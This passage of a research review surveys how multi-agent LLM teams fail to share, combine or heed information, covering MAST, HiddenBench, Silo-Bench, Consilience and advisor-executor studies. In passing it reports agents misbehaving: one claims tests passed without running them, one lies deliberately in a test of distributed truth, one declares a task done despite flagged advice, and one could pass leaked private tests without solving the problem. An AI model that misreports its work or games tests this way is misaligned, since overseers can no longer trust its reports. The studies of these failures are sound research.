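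Some of the debates did divide the evidence. In the versions with assigned roles, an "evidence reader" could see supporting documents, while other agents might have only the question and the debate so far. If the evidence reader left a fact out of its explanation, the other agents might not learn it. But many such cases may have been given another label, which covers failures where assigned roles, access to context or the division of labour led to missing information or poor coordination. That label applies to 393 debates, more than 13 times as many as the label for poor information sharing. So this kind of trouble was more often attributed to how the team was set up than to an agent's failure to communicate.

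In 348 debates (11 percent), the moderator or supervisor did not direct the discussion properly between rounds, for example by failing to ask the right follow-up question. This label only partly matches the unasked clarification, because it also covers failing to enforce checks or preserve a correction. The count is therefore an upper limit on debates in which the agent in charge failed to ask a needed question.

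A low count of withholding can therefore mean that agents seldom held private facts, that they usually passed them on, or that annotators missed the cases where they didn't. All 400 of MAST's open-model runs came from ChatDev and MetaGPT, where agents mostly build on one shared request and on each other's documents. The matplotlib trace and the AppWorld login, both labeled as withholding, came from teams whose agents each had their own tools and sources. To measure how readily agents withhold information, researchers have to create private facts by dividing the evidence among the agents beforehand.

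#### How well the labels match human judgement

Pitre and colleagues did much more human checking than Cemri and colleagues. Three annotators read each of 200 randomly chosen failed debates and described the errors in their own words before seeing the taxonomy. One of the detailed labels fitted 93.4 percent of these errors. The annotators then applied the taxonomy, and their agreement on the detailed labels was 0.73 on the Jaccard measure, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either used. The automatic labels scored 0.84 against the agreed human ones on micro-F1, which combines precision and recall across all labels pooled.

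However, the pooled score can hide errors on rare labels. At the rates in the full set, 200 debates would include only about two cases of poor information sharing, ten of ignored or weakly challenged evidence, and six of interpretation mismatch. The automatic procedure could get every case of poor information sharing wrong and still score well. The validation therefore supports the taxonomy as a whole and the counts of its common labels, but provides little support for the count of 29 for poor information sharing.

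They also gave whole debates to ordinary language models and asked them to assign the labels directly. The models sometimes recovered the broad categories but did badly on the detailed ones, especially where a label required them to follow evidence from one turn to another. MAST's counts come from essentially the same procedure, applied to a different taxonomy and different traces. The result therefore does not carry over exactly, but an annotator also has to follow a fact through a trace to identify withheld or ignored information.

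Even a common label is not perfectly repeatable. A newer OpenAI model checked a separate set of 304 debates for premature consensus (agreeing too early) in two independent runs with nearly identical definitions. The two runs agreed on 81 percent of the debates (kappa 0.62).

The wording of the labelling instructions can affect the counts more than the debates themselves do. Pitre and colleagues labelled 500 debates that ended in the right answer and found communication errors in 34.6 percent of them, against 18.4 percent of comparable failed debates. Poor communication is unlikely to have helped, so the gap probably comes from the instructions. For successful debates, the task was to record any error visible in the trace, while for failed debates it was to identify why the debate had failed. The first version picked up minor faults, such as a weak argument that nobody challenged, which the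 second passed over. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large differences between the two groups.

### Errors in runs that succeed

*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) mainly studies errors in successful runs. It defines an implicit failure as a local error that does not by itself determine how the run ends. For example, an agent may open the wrong web page and immediately go back, or a reviewer may fix a colleague's faulty test. The study uses 1,828 traces from nine combinations of system and benchmark. MAST is the source of 1,048 of the traces, so the study partly re-annotates MAST's data with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

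At least one implicit failure appeared in 140 of the 258 successful traces (54.3 percent) and in 1,181 of the 1,570 failed ones (75.2 percent). The remaining failed traces also contained errors, but the definition of an implicit failure excludes any error that decided the outcome.

The gap between the two groups partly reflects which systems are in them. HyperAgent, for example, contributed 223 traces, all of them failures, with 785 implicit failures in total. But even if every HyperAgent trace contained at least one implicit failure, 71 percent of the other failed traces would still contain one. MAST's counts therefore need cautious reading, because more than half of the successful runs also contain errors, and so finding an error in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure.

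Huang and colleagues had two people review 73 of Gemini's annotations. Both reviewers kept 64, and they never both rejected the same one. They also found 21 errors that Gemini had missed, though they agreed on only five of these. The missed errors were often hard to see without connecting distant parts of a long trace, as when an agent reported that tests had passed but had never run them. In a separate sample of 90 traces, Huang and colleagues added three other models as annotators. Gemini found 157 of the 174 errors that at least three of the four models marked, but 31 percent of the errors Gemini marked did not have that much support.

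Their labels sort errors into types such as failed tool use (24.5 percent) and wrong action (23.0 percent), so they do not isolate the four breakdowns. In one of their examples of a misunderstanding, an orchestrator restarts the search because it fails to notice that another agent has already reached the right page. This would count as ignored input in MAST.

They also traced what became of each error. Of 3,044 implicit failures, the agent that made the error corrected it in 20 percent of cases and worked around it in another 14 percent. An orchestrator stepped in for 10 percent, and ordinary teammates repaired only 42, or 1.4 percent. About 18 percent went uncorrected into later steps, and the rest were trivial or unclear.

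To find out whether such errors matter, Huang and colleagues reran traces from the point of the error, either leaving the faulty step unchanged or correcting it. The unchanged version serves as a control because language models do not behave the same way every time. When AG2 worked on school mathematics problems, rerunning the trace with the error left in turned 42 percent of failed runs into successes, and correcting the error raised this only to 49 percent.

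In four of the seven combinations tested, the correction helped a great deal. For MetaGPT on a multiple-choice knowledge test, 47 percent of failed runs succeeded after the correction, compared with 1 percent after an unchanged rerun. In the other three combinations, the confidence intervals for the benefit included zero. However, the corrections were written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than those in the teams. Some runs may therefore have succeeded because a better model took over for one step, particularly on a test where a single good step can supply the answer. Even so, the experiment tests whether a run would have ended differently without the error, which counting labels cannot do.

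### Counts on newer models

Most counts of the four breakdowns come from models that developers released in 2025 or earlier. The percentages in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) look like a copy of MAST's own diagram, so they probably add no newer counts. The paper uses MAST to analyse agents, running on models such as Gemini 3 Flash, that diagnose faults in computer systems, and it describes its percentages for all 14 modes as rates across its own traces. But they match MAST's October 2025 figures, except that withholding is rounded from 0.85 to 0.8 percent. Two unrelated sets of traces would not produce the same 14 numbers. The agents also worked alone, with no teammate to ignore or withhold information from, so withholding and ignored input should hardly arise.

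Jha and colleagues measured a behaviour related to reasoning-action mismatch. In their study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini abandoned their stated investigation plans more than half the time. Dropping a plan is not always a mismatch, since new evidence can be a good reason to change course. But Jha and colleagues attribute the behaviour partly to agents forgetting steps and stopping too soon, which are closer to MAST's definition of the mismatch.

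*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) counts errors by 2026 models without relying on an LLM annotator. Its escape-room puzzles for teams of agents are built from small tasks with known answers, so a program can label every action right or wrong. Teams using Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48 percent of the rooms and got 89 percent of individual actions right. Teams using GPT-5.4 solved 24 percent of the rooms and got 82 percent of actions right.

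GPT-5.4 got more actions right overall than the older GPT-4.1, but it chose the right puzzle to work on less often, 66 percent of the time compared with 71 percent. It is therefore risky to estimate a newer model's error frequencies by scaling down those of GPT-4o or CodeLlama, because the mix of errors changes as well as the total.

The labels in these traces are more reliable than any of the LLM annotations, but they count wrong actions such as misreading a clue or misusing a tool. The agents' messages also follow a fixed format that includes their intermediate reasoning and results, which probably leaves less room for withholding information than free conversation does. Ma and colleagues also found that some errors did no immediate damage. With GPT-5.4, 11 percent of failed actions occurred in puzzles that the team went on to solve, and the figure ranged from 8 to 30 percent across the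 five models.

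## Withheld information

Annotators rarely record withholding in ordinary runs, where agents often have little private information to keep back. When researchers deliberately divide the evidence among the agents, teams do much worse than a single agent that has all of it, often because no agent mentions a decisive fact.

### What counts as withholding

An agent withholds a fact when four conditions hold together:

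1. The fact is in the agent's context.
2. Another agent needs it for a decision that it has yet to make.
3. A channel exists through which the holder could send it.
4. The holder does not send it before the decision.

Another agent "needs" a fact if having it would change that agent's decision or let it decide something it would otherwise have to guess. As in MAST's definition, withholding doesn't have to be intentional.

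Some cases are hard to judge by these conditions. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, the agent with the manual withholds a fact if it leaves out the right entry when its message had room for it, even though it could not have known which entry was right. Entries that do not fit within the message limit are not withheld, because the agent had no way to send them.

A duty of confidentiality closes the channel in a different way. In a scenario from *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how agents manage private information, a human-resources agent has to plan job cuts with a manager and a finance agent without revealing that one employee is on protected leave. The agent could type the fact into a message, so the channel in the definition has to be one that the holder is allowed to use for that particular fact. The agent is then right to withhold the leave itself, but it may be wrong to withhold everything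 connected with it, since the manager still has to plan and the agent can often give a recommendation without the reason. Current models do this poorly. The best one scored 0.62 out of 1 for managing information, though a low score can come from leaking as well as from silence.

Deliberate concealment meets all four conditions, so it counts, but the agents considered here share a goal and have no motive for it. Lying goes further than concealment because it puts a false fact where the true one should be. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tested this with 120 stories about an object that people move from place to place. Five agents each saw part of the story, and together they had enough to work out where the object ended up. The teams ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. When everyone was honest, a majority found the right place in 72.5 percent of runs.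 When an agent with key evidence about the final location lied, the figure fell to 14.2 percent. (Both figures leave out that agent's own vote.)

The honest runs are more relevant to withheld information. More than a quarter of them failed, although no agent was trying to obstruct the group, and most of these failures ended without a majority for any location. When a liar was present, about half of the failures ended with a majority for the false location. Groups tend to remain undecided when they lack a fact, whereas a false fact gives them an answer they can agree on.

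### Hidden profiles

Social psychologists had already spent decades studying how people fail to share information even when they don't intend to deceive each other. Stasser and Titus (1985) simulated a political caucus in which group members read descriptions of candidates and then discussed whom to choose. Each member's description was incomplete and made the best candidate look worse than he was, but together the members had enough information to identify him as the best. This arrangement became known as a hidden profile.

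For example, three people are choosing between candidates A and B. A has six good points and B has four. Everyone reads all four points about B, but each person reads only two about A, and no two people read the same point about A. Each person therefore sees B ahead four to two, although A is actually ahead six to four.

If each member mentions one of their two private points, everyone knows four points in A's favour (their own two and one from each colleague). The score is then tied, so the group still cannot see that A is better, even though it has shared half of its private points.

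Ordinary conversation also favours B, even if nobody is biased. If each person mentions any given point with probability 0.4, a point that all three know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ ≈ 0.78

while a point that only one person knows comes up with probability 0.4. On average the group hears about three of B's four points and fewer than half of A's six. Stasser and Titus found that discussion tended to confirm the preferences people had brought with them instead of correcting them.

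A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) summarizes its finding that groups spent much more of their discussion on shared than on unique information and were far less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts.

### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns the hidden profile into HiddenBench, a benchmark for language models. In one task, four agents must choose an evacuation site. All four know that West City lies across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, that East Town lies through a tunnel and has a shelter with volunteers, and that North Hill has a school without much privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, but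 not the driveway. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Ruling out the bridge requires combining the facts about the river and the dam, and ruling out the tunnel requires combining the facts about the truck and the fire. The agent that knows about the truck could easily take it for good news about supplies. It also doesn't know that the others haven't heard of the truck, because Li and colleagues do not tell the agents that their information differs. This is again a case of unknown relevance, but here it affects the whole team.

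HiddenBench has 65 such tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, five come from earlier studies of people, and GPT-4.1 generated the other 57. The researchers chose those 57 from 200 candidates, keeping the ones that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80 percent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 percent of the time with only their own facts. This selection partly explains GPT-4.1's low scores before discussion and high scores with full information, but not its scores after discussion.

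Across 15 models, teams whose information was divided among members chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time. Gemini-2.5-Pro's teams did best, at 67.1 percent, and GPT-5-Nano's teams did not improve through discussion. A model's accuracy with full information was a poor predictor of its teams' accuracy.

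People also did the three original tasks. Human groups' accuracy rose from 12.5 percent before discussion to 38.5 percent after it, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent for agents who had all the facts. The agents were better than people at reasoning from the facts but worse at sharing them.

#### Where the discussion fails

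To find out whether agents fail to share facts or fail to combine them, Li and colleagues had each agent state everything it knew in its opening message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Adding an agent that summarized the discussion in every round, and so could only repeat what others had already said, helped less, especially with GPT-4.1, which reached only 24.1 percent.

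So the facts in these tasks are easy to combine, and agents fail because they don't mention them. Telling them to share is not enough. In a separate test on the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 teams reached 36.7 percent accuracy when warned that their information differed and 46.7 percent when told to share all of it. Longer discussions did not reliably help either. Accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and was lower at 20, though with only three tasks the difference could easily be noise.

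Li and colleagues also report that larger groups do worse, with accuracy falling from 51.4 percent for three agents to 2.3 percent for seven. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, there were only five tasks for each size above four, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

They also tried a simple fix. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain, and voted. Nobody told the agents that their information differed. On the same 18 tasks, the three models tested rose from baselines between 3.7 and 17.3 percent to between 72.7 and 80.0 percent.

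Those baselines look too low. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0 percent on the full benchmark but 17.3 percent on these 18 tasks, although 15 of the 18 were a random sample. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the baseline runs probably differed in some other way. The protocol's 72.7 percent for that model is a solid gain over 55.0 percent, but much smaller than the fourfold gain over 17.3 percent. The full-disclosure result is safer because 98.2 percent is close to the maximum whatever the baseline.

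### When the facts arrive and the answer is still wrong

*Silo-Bench* has 30 computational tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list or sorting one, with the data split evenly among 2 to 100 agents. The instructions include hints about the structure of the task, so an agent has less reason to wonder which facts matter. Even so, the best of three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of only 36.9 percent, which suggests a weakness other than failing to recognize which facts matter.

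On the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 had a partial-credit score of 88.0 percent but a success rate of 62.0 percent. The researchers interpret the gap as a failure to combine facts, nearly all of which the agents had between them. The scores don't quite show this, because on these tasks an agent gets partial credit for an answer close to the truth, and an agent that missed a few numbers in a sum would also come close.

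The message logs are better evidence. The researchers classified about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful, and confirmed from the logs that in 86 the agents had received all their data and still gave a wrong answer. One submitted 619 when the answer was 620. Making the data available to everyone was not enough either. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse when its agents worked through shared files than when they broadcast messages (31.5 percent compared with 40.4), although they exchanged about as much information.

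The two benchmarks need not conflict, since they are difficult for different reasons. HiddenBench tasks have few facts and an easy inference, so the hard part is realizing that a fact is worth mentioning. *Silo-Bench* tasks have a lot of data and need an exact result, so much of the difficulty remains after the data arrive. Instructions to share more would do little for an agent that already has all the data but miscalculates the result.

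### Losses that do not show in the answer

A team can also lose facts and still answer correctly. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, measured the two separately with the OffQuery benchmark. Each healthcare case starts with a complete patient description. The researchers showed part of it to every agent and split the rest among them by type of clinical information. After the discussion, they checked how many of the original facts the team could reconstruct and whether it answered a multiple-choice question correctly.

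The table shows GPT-4o's results when all the facts were reliable. In one set of cases the shared information was enough to answer the question, and in the other the agents also needed private facts.

| Score | One agent with all the facts | Facts split among agents | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed record, shared facts enough | 0.882 | 0.580 | 34.2% |
| Reconstructed record, private facts needed | 0.887 | 0.583 | 34.3% |
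| Answer, shared facts enough | 0.943 | 0.878 | 6.9% |
| Answer, private facts needed | 0.910 | 0.797 | 12.4% |

The record lost about a third of its quality, but the answers barely got worse. This is partly by design, since a team can lose private facts without penalty when the question doesn't require them. Real tasks work the same way. A question about a patient's medication may not involve the allergy that one agent never mentioned, and the omission causes harm when somebody later uses the record for something else.

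Wan and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on 100 cases in which the team had answered correctly but its record contained planted false facts. They then asked for a broader clinical plan based on the record. In 43 percent of cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the reliable record. Planted falsehoods may do more harm than missing information, so this figure does not estimate the harm from withholding information. It does suggest that a correct answer is weak evidence that the rest of the record is reliable.

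### The orchestrator as a withholder

In many systems the orchestrator writes the instructions that each sub-agent starts from. If it leaves a fact out, the sub-agent may not be able to tell that anything is missing. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models choose what to tell each sub-agent. Each of its 110 scenarios gives the model two to six roles, such as a dispatcher, a coder and a reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model has to give each role exactly the pieces that role needs. In one version the model lists the pieces by number, and in the other it writes the instructions.

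An attempt passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else. On average, 33 commercial models passed 17.2 percent of attempts. GPT-5.5 did best, at 62.0 percent, and two later GPT-5.6 models passed 42.7 and 35.7 percent.

The most notable omission is the general background to the task, which several roles usually need. Depending on how the team was organised, models left this background out for 12 to 39 percent of the roles that did the work and 17 to 45 percent of the roles that reviewed that work. These figures come from the version in which models list pieces by number, so a scorer cannot have mistaken a paraphrase for an omission.

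In the same version, models also gave roles an average of 2.2 pieces of information per scenario that those roles should not have had. GPT-5.5 averaged about one every two scenarios. Oversharing can matter as much as withholding. If a coder receives the private tests meant for the reviewer, it can write code that passes those tests without solving the problem. Instructing models to tell every sub-agent everything would therefore fix the omissions but worsen the oversharing.

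Sun and colleagues scored the instructions without running the sub-agents. A sub-agent that lacks the background might still do its job by finding it in a file or asking for it. Their five-person team also decided what each role needed without checking whether outsiders would agree. The pass rates are a reasonable measure of how carefully models divide information, but only weak evidence of how often the resulting teams fail.

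### Controlling who speaks and when

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, leave the private facts where they are and control the discussion instead. Each round of their system works as follows:

1. Every agent reports how probable it thinks each answer is. From these reports and the discussion so far, the program computes six numbers: how uncertain the group is, how much the agents disagree, how repetitive the last message was, how much new evidence it contained, how long the discussion has become, and whether the group seems to be agreeing too early. A weighted sum of these gives a single score for the state of the discussion, and lower is better.
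2. A controller proposes what should happen next. It can have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement, offer a fact that nobody has mentioned, or share the facts that best separate the options. The controller can be a set of fixed rules, a small trained network or a language model.
3. The program tries out all the options from the same point and sees how much each one improves the score. The proposal's regret is how far it falls short of the best option. If the regret is above a threshold, the program uses the best option instead.
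4. For a challenge or an explanation, the agent whose view differs most from the group's speaks. For new evidence, it is the agent that has spoken least, since it is the most likely to have something left to say.
5. The message goes to everyone, and the cycle repeats until a limit or a stopping rule ends it. The agents then vote.

The threshold comes from earlier discussions with the same controller. Suppose 19 of them reached this round and the designers want 90 percent reliability. They sort the 19 regrets and take the 18th lowest, since ⌈(19 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 18. If the new discussion resembles the old ones, the regret of the controller's proposal will be at or below this threshold with at least 90 percent probability.

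This guarantee covers only the score after one more message, not the final answer. A bad controller would still meet it, but with a high threshold. Since the program has to try every option to compute the regret, it could pick the best one each time without the controller.

On HiddenBench tasks, the version of Consilience with fixed rules averaged 83 percent across 12 models, compared with 26 percent for agents speaking in a fixed order. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version did at least as well as agents who were given all the facts and voted without discussion. The Consilience and baseline scores probably cover different sets of tasks, because nearly all the Consilience scores are multiples of 1/45, while the baseline scores fit 195 runs, or three runs of all 65 tasks. That could change the gap somewhat but hardly close it. On a second benchmark, about planning trips, the fixed rules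 brought a much smaller gain, from 50 to 65 percent.

The main drawback is the number of model calls. With four agents and four options, trying out each option takes one message and four updated opinions, so a round takes 20 calls, not counting those that rate each message for novelty. An agent speaking in a fixed order needs one. The system also depends on the agents naming a fact that others lack when asked for one. Small models gained less, and Qwen3-0.6B reached 33 percent at best.

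### Routing the facts

A designer who knows how the facts are divided can avoid relying on the agents' judgement. Han tested this with a puzzle that has 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards, each stating one constraint, such as that the answer is neither K nor E. A program deals the cards to several agents. Each agent copies its cards into a fixed format, the program checks every copy against the original card, and the valid copies go into a table. One more agent reads the table and answers.

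| Agents × cards each | Decisive clues covered | Table settles the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 36% | 0% of trials | 26% |
| 3 × 4 | 76% | 94% of trials | 96% |
| 4 × 4 | 100% | 100% of trials | 100% |

The middle row shows that a team needs only enough facts to rule out all but one answer. With routing, agents running on an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter model by 58 percentage points when both made five calls. The larger model could not deduce clues that had never been brought together.

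Routing takes few resources, but someone has to know beforehand which agents hold which facts and where those facts should go. This is easy in Han's puzzle, because every card matters and all cards have the same form. In the evacuation task, the designer would have to know that a truck's route is relevant to the choice of destination, and would then have little need for the agents to discuss it.

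### Exchanging proposals instead of facts

When agents have too many facts to send, or facts the other agent could not interpret, they can still send their conclusions. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tests this with a maze task in which two agents each see a map with half the cells missing and have to agree on a path. Across 32 models, those that solved mazes well alone did worse when paired with a copy of themselves. The drop was especially severe for distilled models, small models trained to imitate larger ones. Weaker models did much better when a stronger model took the opening steps before they continued.

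Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, asked whether agents should send only the move they prefer or a probability for every move. They show in a simplified case why probabilities can carry more. Three hidden numbers, *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub>, are each +1 or −1 with equal chance. Alice sees *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub>, and Bob sees *b*<sub>2</sub>. The probability that action 1 is correct is

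*p* = 0.5 + 0.20*b*<sub>1</sub> + 0.15*b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + 0.10*b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub>

and otherwise action 0 is correct. Suppose the numbers are +1, −1 and +1. Alice cannot work out the terms that involve *b*<sub>2</sub>, which average to zero for her, so she reports 0.70. Bob sees from this that *b*<sub>1</sub> is +1, adds his own −1, and reports 0.55. Alice can tell from 0.55 that *b*<sub>2</sub> must be −1, and with *b*<sub>3</sub> she arrives at 0.45, which is the true value. The right choice is action 0.

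If they send only their preferred action, Alice says 1 and Bob, at 0.55, also says 1. Alice learns nothing about *b*<sub>2</sub>, because Bob would have said 1 either way, and they settle on the wrong action. With these weights, this happens in a quarter of all cases.

The method works here because each private number shifts the estimate by an amount that the other agent can decode. In Chu and Shen's two-connector example, neither agent's fact shifts its estimate, so exchanging probabilities would achieve nothing.

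It also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that moves rated at 70 percent are right about 70 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 and two small GPT-5.4 models on the maze task, and asking for probabilities was often no better than asking for a move. They then trained a small network on 100 solved mazes to calibrate each report, using the raw report and the previous message. After four rounds, the success rate had at least doubled for every model, but it remained far below that of a small model trained directly on such mazes.

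Some of that gain has little to do with private information. The correct move was down or right 97 percent of the time, because every maze ran from the top left to the bottom right. A crude rule replaced the model's report with even odds on down and right whenever the model favoured up or left. This rule did about as well as the calibration for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5. The calibration also needs a set of solved examples for each kind of task, which a team facing a new problem will not usually have.

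Shi and colleagues also had agents send their full responses, including the reasoning, and success fell to nearly zero for both models tested. GPT-5.4-nano could do the task, since it solved more than 85 percent of the mazes when it had the whole map. But even a long response explaining a move may leave out the half of the map that the other agent lacks.

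## Ignored input

Even when a message reaches the right agent, that agent may not adequately consider it in what it does next. This is called ignored input, though an agent should sometimes set a colleague's message aside.

### When the label is justified

An agent may act as though a message had never come for several reasons, and only one of them is ignored input.

| What happened | What the trace shows |
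|---|---|
| The message was lost, late or unread | The text is missing from the agent's context at the step where it decided |
| The agent misunderstood the message | Its reasoning uses the message but gives it the wrong meaning |
| The agent considered the message and rejected it | Its reasoning weighs the message against other evidence |
| The agent ignored the message | The text was in its context and mattered to the decision, but neither its reasoning nor its action took account of it |

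Late messages are easy to mistake for ignored ones. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), agents scheduled meetings on behalf of different people, and a message in a group chat could arrive while its recipient was still replying to an earlier one. In the log, the reply then comes after the message and takes no account of it, although the agent had not seen the message when it wrote the reply. Heavy traffic can also leave delivered requests unread, according to *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026). To tell whether an agent ignored a message, the reader therefore needs the exact context the model had at that step, not just a list of delivered messages.

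Rejected messages are harder to tell apart from ignored ones. Suppose a reviewer agent must decide whether a change to a program is safe to release. It has run the tests, and this method gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. A colleague has only read the code and is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, 100 such changes divide as follows:

- Both are right in 63.
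- Only the reviewer is right in 27.
- Only the colleague is right in 7.
- Both are wrong in 3.

The reviewer and its colleague disagree in 34 cases, and the reviewer is right in 27 of them, or 79 percent. So the reviewer should change its answer only if the colleague gives it new information beyond a verdict, such as an input that makes the program crash.

This sensible policy still fails in the 7 cases where only the colleague is right. A collection of failed runs will include those 7 and none of the 27. In each of the 7, the reviewer had the right answer in its context and did not use it, which looks just like ignored input to a reader who knows the outcome.

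The outcome alone can't justify the label "ignored input". The trace has to show that the message was in the agent's context, that it was relevant to the decision, that nothing else in the context gave a good reason to set it aside, and that the agent's reasoning disregarded it. If the trace does not include the reasoning, we can conclude only that the message made no visible difference. Even a full trace can mislead, as with Chu and Shen's reader agent, which missed facts in a complete message because it ran out of reasoning tokens.

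### Corrections that failed to take hold

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 94.9 percent of the 3,211 failed debates contained a recovery failure, meaning that the group failed to find, repair or keep the better-supported answer after an error, a disagreement or a chance to correct something. A high figure is expected, because under this definition nearly every debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to recover.

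The comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly is more informative. It leaves out the programming tasks and weights the failed debates to match the mix of datasets in the successful ones.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery failure | 37% | 94% |
| Wrong framing that persists after a correction | 8% | 60% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
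| Error in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |

Agents made about as many mistakes of reasoning and evidence in successful debates as in failed ones, but successful groups were much more likely to correct them. In a debate with persistent wrong framing, the agents keep their original reading of the question even after one of them offers a correction or a competing reading.

Failed and successful debates had different labelling instructions, which makes the exact ratios uncertain, but this bias probably does not explain the whole gap between 60 and 8 percent.

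Two of the finer labels for recovery failures come close to ignored input, though most recovery failures are of other kinds. Pitre and colleagues found that agents failed to incorporate a useful correction, contradiction or test result in 494 debates, and ignored a correction or adopted it too weakly in 697. Because a debate can carry both labels, together they cover between 22 and 37 percent of the failed debates, far more than the 4.9 percent labelled as ignored or weakly challenged evidence, which the taxonomy files under communication.

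#### What happened to correct minorities

The agents' answers are evidence that does not depend on an annotator. The initial majority was wrong in 61 percent of debates, and the group reached the right answer in about a third of these. When the initial majority was right, the group moved away from it in about 9 percent of cases.

A correct minority usually lost. In 13.5 percent of all debates, a minority was right at the start but the group ended up wrong. In 5.8 percent, the correct minority won. Larger groups did worse. With three agents, the correct minority lost in 11.4 percent of debates and won in 7.9 percent. With seven agents, it lost in 17.7 percent and won in 2.5 percent.

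These tallies do not show which side was at fault. The majority may have ignored the minority's argument, or the minority may have dropped a correct answer to join the majority, and these two errors need opposite advice.

#### The second round

Pitre and colleagues found that errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers. The share of reasoning errors fell, while the share of errors about consensus rose. In later rounds, recovery failures made up a growing share.

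Part of the peak comes from how the debates were chosen. Every debate in the set had a second round, but fewer had a third or fourth, so later rounds had fewer chances to produce errors. This does not affect the change in the mix of errors, which suggests that many groups settle on a wrong answer as soon as they start discussing.

Agents are also more likely to ignore a correction after reaching a premature consensus. They did so in 16.5 percent of such debates, 1.6 times the rate in comparable debates without a premature consensus. An ignored correction can instead come first, and Pitre and colleagues do not claim that either causes the other.

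### Advice from a stronger model

Ignored input would matter less if agents ignored only weak or doubtful colleagues. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the colleague is clearly better. An executor, Gemini 3 Flash, does the work, and an advisor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the whole history and recommends next steps. The advisor can't act, and the executor is free to ignore its recommendations.

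On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the executor alone solved 18 percent of the tasks and the advisor alone solved 62 percent. The researchers tried several rules for when to consult the advisor, including a controller called ARIA that learned from earlier runs when a consultation was worthwhile. An LLM annotator then assigned each failed run one main cause from MAST's 14 failure modes.

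| Rule for consulting the advisor | Tasks solved | Failures caused mainly by ignored input | Approximate number, out of 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator decides | 29% | 0% | 0 |
| At random moments | 28% | 16% | 17 |
| Fixed triggers (start, end, when stuck) | 41% | 47% | 41 |
| ARIA | 48% | 58% | 45 |
| At every opportunity, up to ten times | 55% | 71% | 48 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the executor disregarded good advice in a larger number of runs. Ignored input therefore did not become more prominent merely because other failures disappeared. The rules that led to the most ignored advice also led to the most solved tasks, so the count is a poor measure of whether consulting an advisor is worthwhile.

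The executor ignored advice most often at the delivery stage, just before it submitted its solution, at a rate of 36 to 40 percent. ARIA made more than half of its SWE-bench consultations at this stage. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, the rate stayed below 7 percent at every stage.

One reason for the difference is that ARIA solved 93 percent of the τ²-bench tasks, which left the annotator only eight failed runs to judge, too few to reveal a pattern like the one on SWE-bench. Sowietzki and colleagues add that the mix of failures depends on how the agents interact as well as on the models.

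The timing of the advice may matter too. On τ²-bench, 82 percent of the consultations came in the middle of the task, when the system usually added the advice to the executor's next instruction, so following it was the next step. To follow advice given at delivery, an agent has to reopen work it considers finished. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

The annotator that labeled the runs was the same model as the advisor, which might incline it to side with the advice. People checked 40 runs and agreed with the main cause it assigned in 35, but in only 7 of the 10 runs that used ARIA. In every run they checked where the advisor's last review had flagged the work as off track, they confirmed that the advice had reached the executor, which made no correction and declared the task done.

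Sowietzki and colleagues labelled only failed runs, so, as in the reviewer example, their counts do not show how often the executor ignored advice and turned out to be right. Given success rates of 18 versus 62 percent, though, the executor on SWE-bench should generally have followed the advice.

### Problems that nobody takes on

In a larger team, an agent can notice a problem and leave it because fixing it seems to be someone else's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. They compared a single agent with a nine-agent team of one project manager and eight programmers who each built one part of a program.

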